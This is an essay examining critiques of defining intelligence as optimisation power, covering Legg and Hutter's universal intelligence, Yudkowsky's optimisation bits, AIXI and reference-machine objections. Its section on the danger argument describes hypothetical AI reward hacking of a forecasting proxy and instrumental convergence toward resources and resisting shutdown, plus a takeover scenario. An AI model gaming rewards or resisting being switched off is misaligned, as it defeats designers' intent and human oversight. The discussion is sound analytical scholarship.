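# Critiques of defining intelligence as optimisation power

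## What does it mean to define intelligence as optimisation power?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often define a system's intelligence by how reliably, and in how many different circumstances, it can bring about particular outcomes. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the standard wording: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." A year later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, published a closely related definition based on what he called optimisation power, meaning how far a system pushes the world into outcomes that rank high on some preference order. Here, "the optimisation definition" refers to this whole family of definitions.

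Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have all objected to defining intelligence as optimisation power. Their objections have drawn more attention than a dispute about a word usually does, because some of the best-known arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic start from this definition.

Legg and Hutter reached their definition by looking for a common core in what psychologists had written about human intelligence. In most of the psychologists' definitions, an intelligent individual deals with some environment, succeeds there relative to some goal, and copes with situations it could not have foreseen. Legg and Hutter collected more than 70 definitions in all, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) sorts a version of this collection into 18 definitions from dictionaries, 35 from psychologists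 and 18 from AI researchers, and dismisses the first two groups as "black boxes containing human parts". This complaint is fair for some of them. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, but as Legg and Hutter pointed out, abstract thinking then has to be defined instead.

For people who build machines, much of the appeal of defining intelligence by results is that the definition applies to anything that acts, whether a person, a dog or a chess program, without referring to neurons, language or consciousness. Legg and Hutter treat reasoning, planning and learning as capacities that produce intelligence, and they leave open which of them a given system must have. They also wanted an absolute scale. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, which is little help with machines whose performance may differ by many orders of magnitude.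 The definition can also be expressed mathematically. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses Legg and Hutter's measure as the continuum on which to place human-level AI and superintelligence.

### Reward summed over every environment

The formal version starts from a loop in which an agent sends an action to its environment, the environment sends back an observation and a reward (a number between 0 and 1), and the agent acts again. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses whether two tossed 50-cent coins will land with 0, 1 or 2 heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The player is the agent, and the coins and whoever pays out are the environment. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If they are biased, a good player notices and changes the guess.

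The reward replaces the instructions a tester would give a person. A tester cannot explain a task to a rat or an arbitrary program, but can reward success, as a trainer does by giving a dog treats.

An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every computable environment, summed with more weight on simpler environments:

Υ(π) = Σ over μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent: any rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
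- μ is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in μ. Because of the cap it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A long random string has high complexity.
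- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, a capital upsilon, is the resulting score.

Some such weighting is unavoidable, because equal weights on infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite sum. Legg and Hutter chose theirs to match Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but 58 is the wrong answer on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. A technical concern is that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of reference machine, the universal computer used to measure how simple an environment is.

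Suppose, for example, that only two environments exist, A with a complexity of 2 bits and B with a complexity of 5 bits.

| | Environment A (K = 2, weight 1/4) | Environment B (K = 5, weight 1/32) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | expected reward 0.9 | expected reward 0.1 | 0.225 + 0.003 ≈ 0.228 |
| Agent 2 | expected reward 0.6 | expected reward 0.9 | 0.150 + 0.028 ≈ 0.178 |

Agent 2 comes second although its simple average is higher (0.75 against 0.5). Even a perfect score in B would add only 0.031 to its total, less than half of Agent 1's lead in A.

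Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low by the same arithmetic, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue achieves nothing in the rest. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which action paid off after which observation. They rank AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, highest. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, and none could calculate Υ exactly, because K is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition that practical tests might one day approximate.

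The score also rewards good decisions rather than lucky ones, which Legg and Hutter illustrate with another game. Twenty $10 notes lie on a table. The questioner points to each in turn, and the player gets the note by saying yes or loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying yes, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew.

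### Counting the halvings

Yudkowsky's measure needs less machinery, and in its basic form it applies to a single outcome. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) introduced it in September of that year, and his *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) restated it a month later. List the outcomes that could have happened and rank them by the system's preferences. Then find the share of them that are at least as good as the one that did happen. The optimisation power is the number of times one has to halve the full set to get down to that share:

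optimisation power in bits = log₂(1 ÷ share of outcomes at least as good)

If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and a system reaches the best, the share of outcomes at least as good is 1/1,024, and the system has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. If it reaches the 256th best, the share is a quarter and the system has exerted 2 bits. Reaching the worst outcome takes zero bits, since every outcome is at least as good. Twenty bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million. When outcomes are not equally likely, the share is measured by probability, using the probabilities that would hold if nothing were steering the outcome. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several proposals, beginning with Yudkowsky's, and explicitly includes this baseline as either what one expects if nobody acts or the result of some default action.

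Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the possible arrangements of its atoms would be a car, and even fewer would be as good as a Corolla by a driver's standards. The Corolla is therefore heavily optimised, though not optimal, since better cars exist.

He measured intelligence as optimisation power, in bits, divided by the resources used. He had already made this adjustment in the September essay, because a blind search through every possibility can also hit a tiny target if it runs for long enough. Suppose two programs each reach a 10-bit outcome, one after 2 hours of computing and the other after 20. The first achieves 5 bits an hour and the second 0.5, so the first is more intelligent. His standard example of inefficient optimisation is natural selection. It produced the butterfly, which no engineer can yet build, but it took vastly more time and material than engineers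 use, and he calls it stupid by human standards.

*Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, which Yudkowsky published on 28 October 2008, sets out this refinement. It defines intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources needed, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into the system itself. "Cross-domain" adds the breadth that Legg and Hutter get by summing over environments.

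The two accounts disagree about whether efficiency is part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would think it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They consider efficiency desirable in an intelligent machine but leave it out of the definition.

### Where the goal comes from

A second difference between the two measures is less obvious than the first but matters more for arguments about danger. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment supplies the reward, so the tester sets a different task by changing the environment, not the agent. Legg and Hutter describe the agent as trying to maximise reward, but their formula adds up the reward the agent receives and has no term for what the agent is trying to do.

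They conceded that this is a simplification, since rewards do not come from the universe itself. The pain of touching something hot, for example, is an interpretation that happens inside the person. A more accurate model, they wrote, would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. But they ruled out giving the agent full control of its own reward, because it could then award itself the maximum forever and the measurement would be meaningless.

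Yudkowsky's measure, by contrast, requires someone to first ascribe a preference order to the system itself. Reversing the ranking of the 1,024 outcomes turns the 10-bit success into a zero-bit failure, although nothing in the world has changed. The ascribed preferences also need some constraint, because any behaviour looks perfectly optimised if one supposes that the system wanted exactly what happened. Yudkowsky's test is whether ascribing preferences improves prediction. Deep Blue passes because a spectator who has no idea what the next move will be can still predict that Deep Blue will win. A coin that always lands heads does not pass, since "the coin wants to land heads" predicts nothing beyond "the coin always lands heads".

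A high universal intelligence score roughly describes a system's capability, meaning what it can do when directed at a task, whether or not it has aims of its own. Giving a system a high score in Yudkowsky's bits already assumes some goal-directedness, meaning behaviour organised around a particular outcome. Writers who use the two formulas interchangeably can go from claiming that a system is capable to claiming that it is goal-directed without noticing.

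### Prediction and steering

Many general readers will know the definition from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The book defines intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book, explains this choice by analogy with engines. A physicist might count a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel as engines because each converts some other form of energy into motion, even though their insides have almost nothing in common.

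Defining intelligence as optimisation power means defining it by what a system does, which is to predict and steer. The stock market predicts short-term share prices better than nearly any individual. The chess program Stockfish steers within chess by forcing the board towards checkmate, whatever its opponent tries. Both fit the definition, although they share very little with each other or with a human brain in their inner components.

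Yudkowsky and Soares stress an asymmetry between the two kinds of work. There is only one reality to predict, so good predictors with the same information converge on the same answers. Steering has a free parameter, the destination. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and want contrary things. If Alice hates pineapple on pizza and Bob loves it, a pineapple pizza is evidence that Bob steered well and that Alice blundered. (How far anyone could build a system that only predicts is a separate matter; Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it, because good prediction itself takes planning.)

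They do not claim that theirs is the only correct definition. Readers may use another for other purposes, since "Words are just words", as long as they remember that in the book "artificial intelligence" means artificial prediction and steering. The definition is therefore a stipulation, and ordinary usage cannot refute it, but one can still ask whether it brings in assumptions that the book later presents as findings.

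### The argument about danger

The danger argument begins from the free destination, and it uses a handful of further terms.

A misspecified goal is a stated or trained objective that differs from what its designers wanted. It often enters through a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted, such as a score or a reward signal. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a designer who wants an AI to make good forecasts and rewards it in proportion to the number it attaches to the correct answer. Training then produces an AI that attaches an absurdly large number to every answer. When the designer requires the numbers to sum to 100 percent, the AI puts all 100 on the likeliest answer. With an 80 percent favourite, that scores 0.8 on average, while an accurate split of 80 and 20 scores 0.68. (The supplement gives the second figure as 0.64, which leaves out the 0.04 from the less likely answer.) Both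 results are reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. A reward based on the logarithm of the probability fixes the forecasting problem by making the accurate answer score best on average. For steering, Yudkowsky and Soares write, no simple scoring rule that resists gaming can grade whether an AI is trying to reach the destination people want.

The orthogonality thesis is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If it is true, a system will not adopt goals that humans approve of merely by becoming more intelligent. The thesis concerns only which combinations are possible and includes no estimate of how likely each one is.

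Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. An agent that aims to cure a disease and one that aims to win at chess would both do better with more computing power, and neither could keep pursuing its goal if someone switched it off.

Together, these claims form an argument. Designers train a system on a proxy and so give it a misspecified goal, which its intelligence does not correct. The system gathers resources and resists interference in pursuit of that goal. The more intelligent it is, meaning the better it is at reaching outcomes, the less anyone can do to stop it.

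Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the 2025 book, argues that the definition already contains the conclusion, through "a linguistic sleight of hand". Presumably the objection is that if intelligence simply is steering, a more intelligent machine by definition steers the world harder, so most of the case for catastrophe has been made before anyone offers evidence about machines. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky answered a related complaint, that an AI is mechanical and therefore not really intelligent. If that AI then breaks into the internet, builds molecular nanotechnology and wipes out humanity, he wrote, "You are still dead". His argument required only a powerful optimisation process, whether or not it was called intelligent.

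The charge and the reply concern different questions. The first is whether the optimisation definition is right, that is, whether intelligence is the ability to bring about outcomes and whether that ability is a definite quantity. The second is whether the argument for danger needs the definition or would work equally well with another word in place of "intelligence". Answering one question doesn't settle the other. A critic might prove that Stockfish is not intelligent, but it would still win at chess. A reader might also accept the definition and still doubt that a machine able to reach many goals would pursue any of them of its own accord.

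## Do the proposed formulas measure a definite quantity?

A critic can accept that intelligence is the ability to reach outcomes and still deny that either formula measures it, because both leave choices to the person applying them. To compute universal intelligence, that person has to choose a reference machine. To compute optimisation power, they have to list the possible outcomes, give each a baseline probability and decide what the system prefers. Two careful people can choose differently, and may then disagree about which of two systems is more intelligent.

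### Choosing the reference machine

A reference machine works like a programming language. The length of the shortest program that describes an environment depends on which commands the language contains. A language with a built-in command for shuffling cards can describe poker in fewer bits than a language without one.

The choice of machine hardly matters for some purposes. A program written for one machine will run on another if a translator comes first, so changing the machine can lengthen the shortest description of anything by at most the length of the translator. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that this limit is enough for prediction, where changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. In universal intelligence, however, each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit translator can change the weight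 by a factor of about a thousand, and no later step in the calculation corrects for this.

Three bits are enough to reverse the ranking of the two toy agents. With A at 2 bits and B at 5, Agent 1 won by 0.228 to 0.178. Now take a machine whose language makes B the 2-bit environment and A the 5-bit one:

| | Environment A (K = 5, weight 1/32) | Environment B (K = 2, weight 1/4) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
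| Agent 1 | expected reward 0.9 | expected reward 0.1 | 0.028 + 0.025 = 0.053 |
| Agent 2 | expected reward 0.6 | expected reward 0.9 | 0.019 + 0.225 = 0.244 |

Agent 2 now scores more than four times as much as Agent 1, although both agents behave as before in the same environments.

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proves that a more extreme machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on one environment. On this machine, the one-digit program "1" runs a favoured environment. Programs that begin with between 1 and n zeros followed by a 1 never halt, and the machine reads ordinary programs only after n + 1 zeros. The favoured environment therefore has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have less than 2^(−n). With n = 10, an agent's score is half its expected reward in the favoured environment plus less than 0.001. If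 that environment is chess against an opponent whom Deep Blue reliably beats, Deep Blue moves from below a crude table-keeping program to almost the top of the scale.

### AIXI at the bottom of the scale

Hutter devised the measure with Legg, and his later paper with Jan Leike contains the most damaging results about it. AIXI, the supposed top scorer, needs its own reference machine to determine which environments are simple, and it scores highest only if the measure uses the same machine.

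An AIXI built on one reference machine can score close to 0 when measured on another. Whatever its first action is, there is a computable environment in which that action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever. Because the environment is computable, some reference machine gives it 99.9 percent of the weight. On that machine, every agent scores either at most 0.001 or at least 0.999. AIXI is in the first group, and any agent that starts with a different action is in the second, however foolishly it behaves afterwards.

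Leike and Hutter also kept the measure fixed and changed the machine inside AIXI. They used an environment that looks normal as long as the agent follows a chosen rule of behaviour, but sends the agent to hell the first time it deviates. If AIXI's prior gives this environment enough weight, AIXI follows the rule as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. It therefore never finds out that deviating would not have led to hell. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. If the rule predicts every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI does the same, which is worse than guessing at random.

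For any computable rule of behaviour, including doing nothing, there is therefore a reference machine on which the rule has nearly the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

These are existence proofs, so they leave open whether two machines that anyone would seriously propose disagree by much. Banning the strange machines, for instance by requiring short translators to and from some ordinary machine, might not exclude the dogmatic machine, which is not very far from an ordinary one. If AIXI abandons the rule only when its expected reward drops below 0.001, the translator that runs ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine needs only 10 bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the rule, which is short when the rule is to do nothing. The ban also requires somebody to say which machine is the ordinary one, so the choice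 of machine remains. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by imagining universal machines simulating one another, with shorter translators more probable, and asking which machines would predominate in the long run. Leike and Hutter report that there is no stable answer.

### Giving every environment the same weight

Hibbard also questions whether the formula should favour simple environments at all. Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between answers, but the environments in the formula are questions, and longer programs are arguably harder questions that should count for more. With infinitely many environments, however, the weights have to shrink towards zero, so longer programs can't keep counting for more.

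Hibbard therefore made the number of environments finite. He cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information, in which case it has a finite number of possible states. His environments are finite-state machines, each with a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state, the observation and the reward for every action. He averages an agent's reward over all such machines between a lower and an upper size, and gives machines of the same size equal weight regardless of program length.

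Under Hibbard's measure, every agent can end up equally intelligent. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all finite problems. Hibbard proved a counterpart, which states that if no environment ever returns to an earlier state, every agent's score equals the plain average of the possible rewards.

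A one-round game shows why. The agent can go left or right, and each direction gives a reward of either 0 or 1. There are four possible environments: neither direction gives 1, only left does, only right does, or both do. Whichever way the agent goes, it earns 1 in two of the four. What it learns in the first round doesn't help in a second, because among the environments in which left gave 1 the first time, left gives 1 again in exactly half. Hibbard's proof similarly pairs each environment with another that differs only in the reward for one action in one state. Since the agent passes through that state at most once, it cannot tell the two environments apart beforehand.

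The condition about repeated states matters because an agent could profit from remembering situations that recur exactly. Hibbard thinks the condition holds in the physical universe, because the second law of thermodynamics implies that some irreversible process is always under way. People still learn from experience, though, since new situations resemble old ones. An average over all possible worlds does not reflect this, because in most of them the past is no guide to the future. A useful measure has to favour worlds where the past is a guide, and someone has to decide which kinds of regularity to favour.

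### Replies that narrow the set of environments

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to find out by experiment how much the choice matters. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), generates environments as random programs in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols. Longer programs are less likely to come up, so the test favours simplicity without requiring a calculation of complexity. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round and reversed the sign of the rewards in half the cases, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

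MC-AIXI, an approximation to AIXI that a real computer can run, scored highest over episodes of 100,000 rounds. Three standard learning algorithms came next, followed by a program that only tracks which action has given the highest average reward. Legg and Veness had expected this order, and it roughly held when they changed the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the order in which the environment program writes rewards and observations. But MC-AIXI learns slowly and lost first place in shorter episodes, so the ranking depended on episode length even with the reference machine fixed.

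AIQ turns an uncomputable definition into a number with error bars, but it leaves out every environment that takes too long to run and ties the score to one small programming language. Legg and Veness admit that they tried only one reference machine, though they are somewhat encouraged that the first one they tried gave sensible results. "Sensible" here means that the agents they already thought more intelligent scored higher. That is a reasonable way to check a measure, but it means that their own judgement is still the standard and the formula applies it systematically.

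The same difficulty arises with people. Legg and Veness discuss experiments by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, who compared humans with a simple learning algorithm in small environments of 3, 6 or 9 randomly connected states. The humans did no better than the algorithm. Legg and Veness suspect that such random environments suit algorithms better than people. They may be right, but anyone who rejects a set of environments because humans score badly in it is already assuming that humans are more intelligent than the algorithm.

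Another reply is to weight environments by how likely they are in the actual world. Legg and Veness consider a reference machine that already contains three-dimensional space and elementary physics or, in the extreme case, one that closely resembles reality. Hibbard suggests the milder option of an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, which would favour environments that vary smoothly, as the physical world mostly does. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, proposes starting from the usual simplicity weights and updating them on data from our universe. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has likewise defined a "pragmatic general intelligence" relative to a stated distribution of goals and environments.

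This is the natural choice for an argument about danger, because an agent that would be formidable only under different laws of physics is no threat. But it gives up the absolute scale that Legg and Hutter wanted, and it doesn't entirely remove the reference machine. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, another LessWrong essay, conditions the weights on a detailed model of the known world, and its author argues in the comments that the choice of machine matters less as the model grows more detailed. The dogmatic prior suggests a limit to this. An environment that punishes one action looks the same as a normal one until somebody takes that action, so data can rule out punishments only for actions that someone has tried, and the original weights still determine how much environments that punish untried actions count.

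Legg and Veness hoped that very powerful agents would escape the problem. They expected AIXI to score well on any machine if it could practise on sample environments before the test. Leike and Hutter's constructions allow no practice, so they do not strictly refute that expectation, but agents rarely get to practise an irreversible first move.

### What counts as an outcome?

Optimisation power has no reference machine, but its baseline causes a similar problem. In the earlier example, a system exerts 10 bits by reaching the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes. If 960 of the others were never physically reachable, removing them leaves 64 outcomes, and the same achievement is worth 6 bits. The result therefore depends heavily on how many unreachable outcomes the baseline includes.

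Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* examines an informal version of the measure, based on how many random tries it would take to find an equally good solution. Armstrong asks what counts as a random try. One could shuffle atoms, car parts, or complete designs that already work, and each choice would give a Toyota Corolla a different number of bits. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thinks finding the right default distribution is the entire problem. It is easier to get a taco in Berkeley than in a desert, but the formula reflects this only if the default distribution already does.

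The baseline also has to exclude the system being measured. If a friend is driving you to the airport and you know the friend is competent, you expect to arrive whatever turns the car takes, so arriving is no surprise and counts for almost no bits. To get a larger number, you have to imagine the car taking random turns at every junction while the roads, the car and the traffic stay the same. This is easy enough for a driver, but it is much less clear what the world would look like if you removed the steering done by a company or a government and left everything else in place.

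Armstrong also complains that the measure depends on how hard a solution is to find and not on how good it is. An AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, "is not one to fear", he writes. One commenter gives the example of a problem where half of all solutions are already worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single bit is enough to get one of them, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. Another commenter defends the measure by saying that in such a case the world offers little room for improvement. That seems correct, but it means that nobody can convert bits into consequences without knowing the particular problem.

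Two systems can also exert the same number of bits while differing greatly in ability. Another comment on Armstrong's post compares subtraction with Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that make a long logical formula true. If both problems are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed, a pocket calculator exerts as many bits as a machine that solves satisfiability problems efficiently, although no one knows a fast general method for those. Yudkowsky's division by resources makes this worse if the satisfiability solver uses more computing than the calculator, because it rates the calculator as more intelligent.

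### Attempts at an axiomatic measure

Yudkowsky's formula uses only the order of the outcomes, so it treats a second-best outcome the same whether it is a narrow miss or a disaster. Several people have tried to account for how much better one outcome is than another. This requires utilities, which are numbers that express strength of preference. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, just as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so a sound measure must give the same answer whichever scale one uses.

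Alex Altair encountered this problem in *mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), which tentatively considered a measure based on the rate at which expected utility grows, relative to its current size. By this measure, an increase from 10 to 12 is a gain of 20 percent. Adding 90 to every utility leaves all the preferences unchanged, but the same improvement, now from 100 to 102, becomes a gain of 2 percent.

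*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gets around the shifting zero by counting utility from the worst possible outcome, but then the score depends on outcomes that cannot happen. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Reaching the best one scores 0.81 bits. Add to the list a catastrophe with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of occurring, and the score becomes 1.58. (The essay describes the effect as a fall towards zero, but the formula gives a rise.)

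There is a proof that explains why these attempts keep failing. It starts from six requirements that all sound reasonable:

- Small changes in the inputs should produce small changes in the score.
- Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number should make no difference.
- Adding a constant to all the utilities should make no difference.
- An action that leaves expected utility where it was should score zero.
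- An action with higher expected utility should score higher.
- The score of a gamble between two actions should be the average of their scores, weighted by probability.

Only expected utility, measured from the default in some chosen unit, satisfies all six conditions, so requiring them all gives back the quantity we started with. One can still choose the unit cleverly, but optimisation power does not become a separate quantity, unlike information, which did when Claude Shannon defined it.

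Yudkowsky's own formula breaks three of the six, and the same three outcomes show how. One action reaches the middle outcome for certain. Its expected utility is 3, and since two of the three outcomes are at least that good, it scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. A second action gives an even chance of the best and the worst outcomes. Its expected utility is only 2, but it scores higher, at half of log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits.

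Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, suggested dropping the last requirement. He measures the optimisation exerted by an action that improves on the default as the size of the smallest disturbance to the default that would have achieved an equally good result. With a matching rule for actions that make things worse, this measure satisfies the other five requirements. It still requires a default distribution and someone to specify the system's goals.

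Preferences are hard to supply because any system looks perfectly optimised for whatever it did. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests averaging over all utility functions, with more weight on simple ones. This avoids having to guess the system's preferences, but simplicity is again relative to a reference machine.

*Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* accepts all this and gives up on a general measure. It treats the work done by an optimiser as undefined until someone has specified the possible configurations, the events, their probabilities and the objectives, after which the number is definite.

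### Agents that are part of the world

Both formulas also treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on. In Legg and Hutter's loop, nothing in the environment can damage or reprogram the agent. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* calls this the duality or anvil problem. A real robot can drop an anvil on its own computer, and it has to model a world that is larger than its memory and contains the robot itself. If the description of the environment μ already includes the hardware that runs the agent π, the two are no longer separate, and the expected reward of π in μ has no obvious meaning.

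Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a repair, which the essay reviews. They start with a process that generates the whole history of a world, and they set the initial contents of one part of that world, such as the memory of a computer that controls a robot. They then let the world run and score those contents by how good the resulting history is. The agent is now part of the world and can be damaged like anything else in it. The essay objects that this framework is too general unless one says more about how the world runs, and its own version adds a model of the known dynamics.

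To compare two programs, an embedded measure also needs a decision theory, which determines what would have happened if the other program had been in the machine. Evidential decision theory, which judges a choice by what it is evidence for, favours programs that tend to occur in pleasant universes, even if the programs did nothing to make those universes pleasant. Causal decision theory judges a choice only by its effects. The causal version of the measure assumes a miracle that puts the program in place without changing the past, which causes trouble when another agent has predicted what the program will do. Suppose the predictor has filled two boxes and has put more in the first if it expects the program to leave the second alone. The causal measure favours a program that takes both boxes and so finds less in them. The essay prefers a third version but has no proof that any agent satisfies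 its definition of maximal intelligence.

This gap matters for instrumental convergence, which concerns acquiring resources and continuing to operate. The original formula can represent something like death as an environment that stops responding, but it cannot represent the benefit of acquiring a faster computer, because its agent is a fixed rule with no limit on computation.

### How much precision does the danger argument need?

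Some claims about advanced AI need an exact scale, such as the claim that a machine is a thousand times more intelligent than a person, or a curve of intelligence extended into the future. Both require units that represent the same amount of intelligence at both ends of the scale, and neither formula provides such units.

The argument that more intelligent systems are harder to stop needs only an ordering of systems by intelligence. Hutter defined intelligence as an order relation in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), though he wondered how useful it would be for agents of middling intelligence. But an ordering still depends on the choice of weights for different environments. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, because for any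 two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards what the first does and punishes what the second does.

This result does not apply to a limited list of tasks. An agent with an expected score of 0.95 in both A and B beats Agent 1 and Agent 2 on every weighting, even though the ranking of those two depends on the machine. Similarly, if two systems pursue the same goal and each reaches a definite outcome, changing the baseline can alter the gap between their optimisation power scores but cannot rank the worse outcome higher.

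Comparisons of this limited kind are probably enough for the argument about danger. One commenter on Armstrong's post would put several optimisers in a room and see which is left at the end. The results could be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and a different room might favour a different winner. But the test is close to what people who worry about AI want to know, which is whether a machine would win a conflict with humans on this planet. The relevant tasks would include obtaining money and computing power, breaking into other systems, persuading people and planning against opponents who adapt. A machine that outperformed people at all of these would be hard to stop, whatever its universal intelligence. But anyone who argues this way has to show superiority on those particular tasks, and cannot infer it from a high score in chess or mathematics just because the word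 "intelligence" covers them all.

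## Is reaching outcomes the same thing as being intelligent?

Even if a list of tasks, with success defined for each, settled the measurement problems, a system that succeeded at those tasks might still not be intelligent in the ordinary sense. The optimisation definition might include things that reach outcomes without any intelligence, or leave out intelligent people who achieve very little.

### Thermostats and natural selection

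If a room without a thermostat were equally likely to settle at any of 32 temperatures, a thermostat that keeps it at the best one would exert 5 bits of optimisation power. A person adjusting the boiler valve by hand could do no better and would use far more energy. Dividing optimisation power by the resources used would therefore make the thermostat more intelligent than the person at this task, a result that hardly anyone would want from a definition of intelligence.

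Requiring breadth solves this problem. A thermostat can only regulate temperature, so its universal intelligence is close to zero, for the same reason as Deep Blue's. Yudkowsky's definition also requires optimisation across many domains.

Natural selection is harder to exclude because it is broad. It has produced organisms that fly, digest wood and survive antibiotics, in almost every habitat on Earth. Yudkowsky gives it a low score because it is wasteful, but the score is not zero. Many people would say it has no intelligence, because nothing in the process foresees a result.

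How much this matters depends on whether intelligence has a threshold. Coelho Mollo considers the same question about bacteria, fungi and plants in *Intelligent Behaviour* (*Erkenntnis*, 2022). On a liberal view, nearly everything that behaves has some intelligence, though usually very little. On a conservative view, the word applies only above a certain level, which may be vague. Coelho Mollo prefers the conservative view because scientists already call the simpler processes "cognition", and calling bacteria slightly intelligent adds nothing. A defender of the optimisation definition can also adopt a threshold without changing the measure, just as we call only some people tall although everyone has a height.

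### Block's stored conversations

The best-known counterexample to any definition of intelligence by results is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block was criticising a revised version of the Turing test. In the original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block removed the judge, who might be gullible or prejudiced, and considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

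Block's machine has this capacity. A very large team first lists every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. English has a finite number of words and people type at a finite speed, so the list is finite. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. The interrogator replies, and the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences. It continues this way for the hour and never gives a foolish answer. Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

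Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. The processing does not have to be human. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but whose minds work quite differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He rules out only some kinds of processing, such as looking up a reply that somebody has already written.

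Block rejects the objection that every computer merely displays the intelligence of its programmers. He argues that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own. If the stored-conversation machine makes a clever pun, however, one of its programmers had already thought of that pun. The argument also applies beyond conversation. A robot's sensors can register only a finite number of different inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of inputs.

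A large enough lookup table counts as an agent in Legg and Hutter's framework. If it matches a person response for response, it gets the same score as that person for as long as its entries last. Adding more environments to the test does not rule the table out, because it can have entries for those as well.

Requiring an intelligent system to use resources economically does exclude Block's machine. Block quotes an estimate that there are 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words and assumes, arbitrarily as he admits, that 10^15 of them make sense. There are then 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations of 100 sentences, while the universe can hold only 10^90 bits, according to an estimate that Hibbard cites. Dividing by the resources used, as Yudkowsky proposes, therefore reduces the machine's score to almost nothing. So does his alternative of dividing by the earlier optimisation that went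 into the system, because the programmers did all the work in advance.

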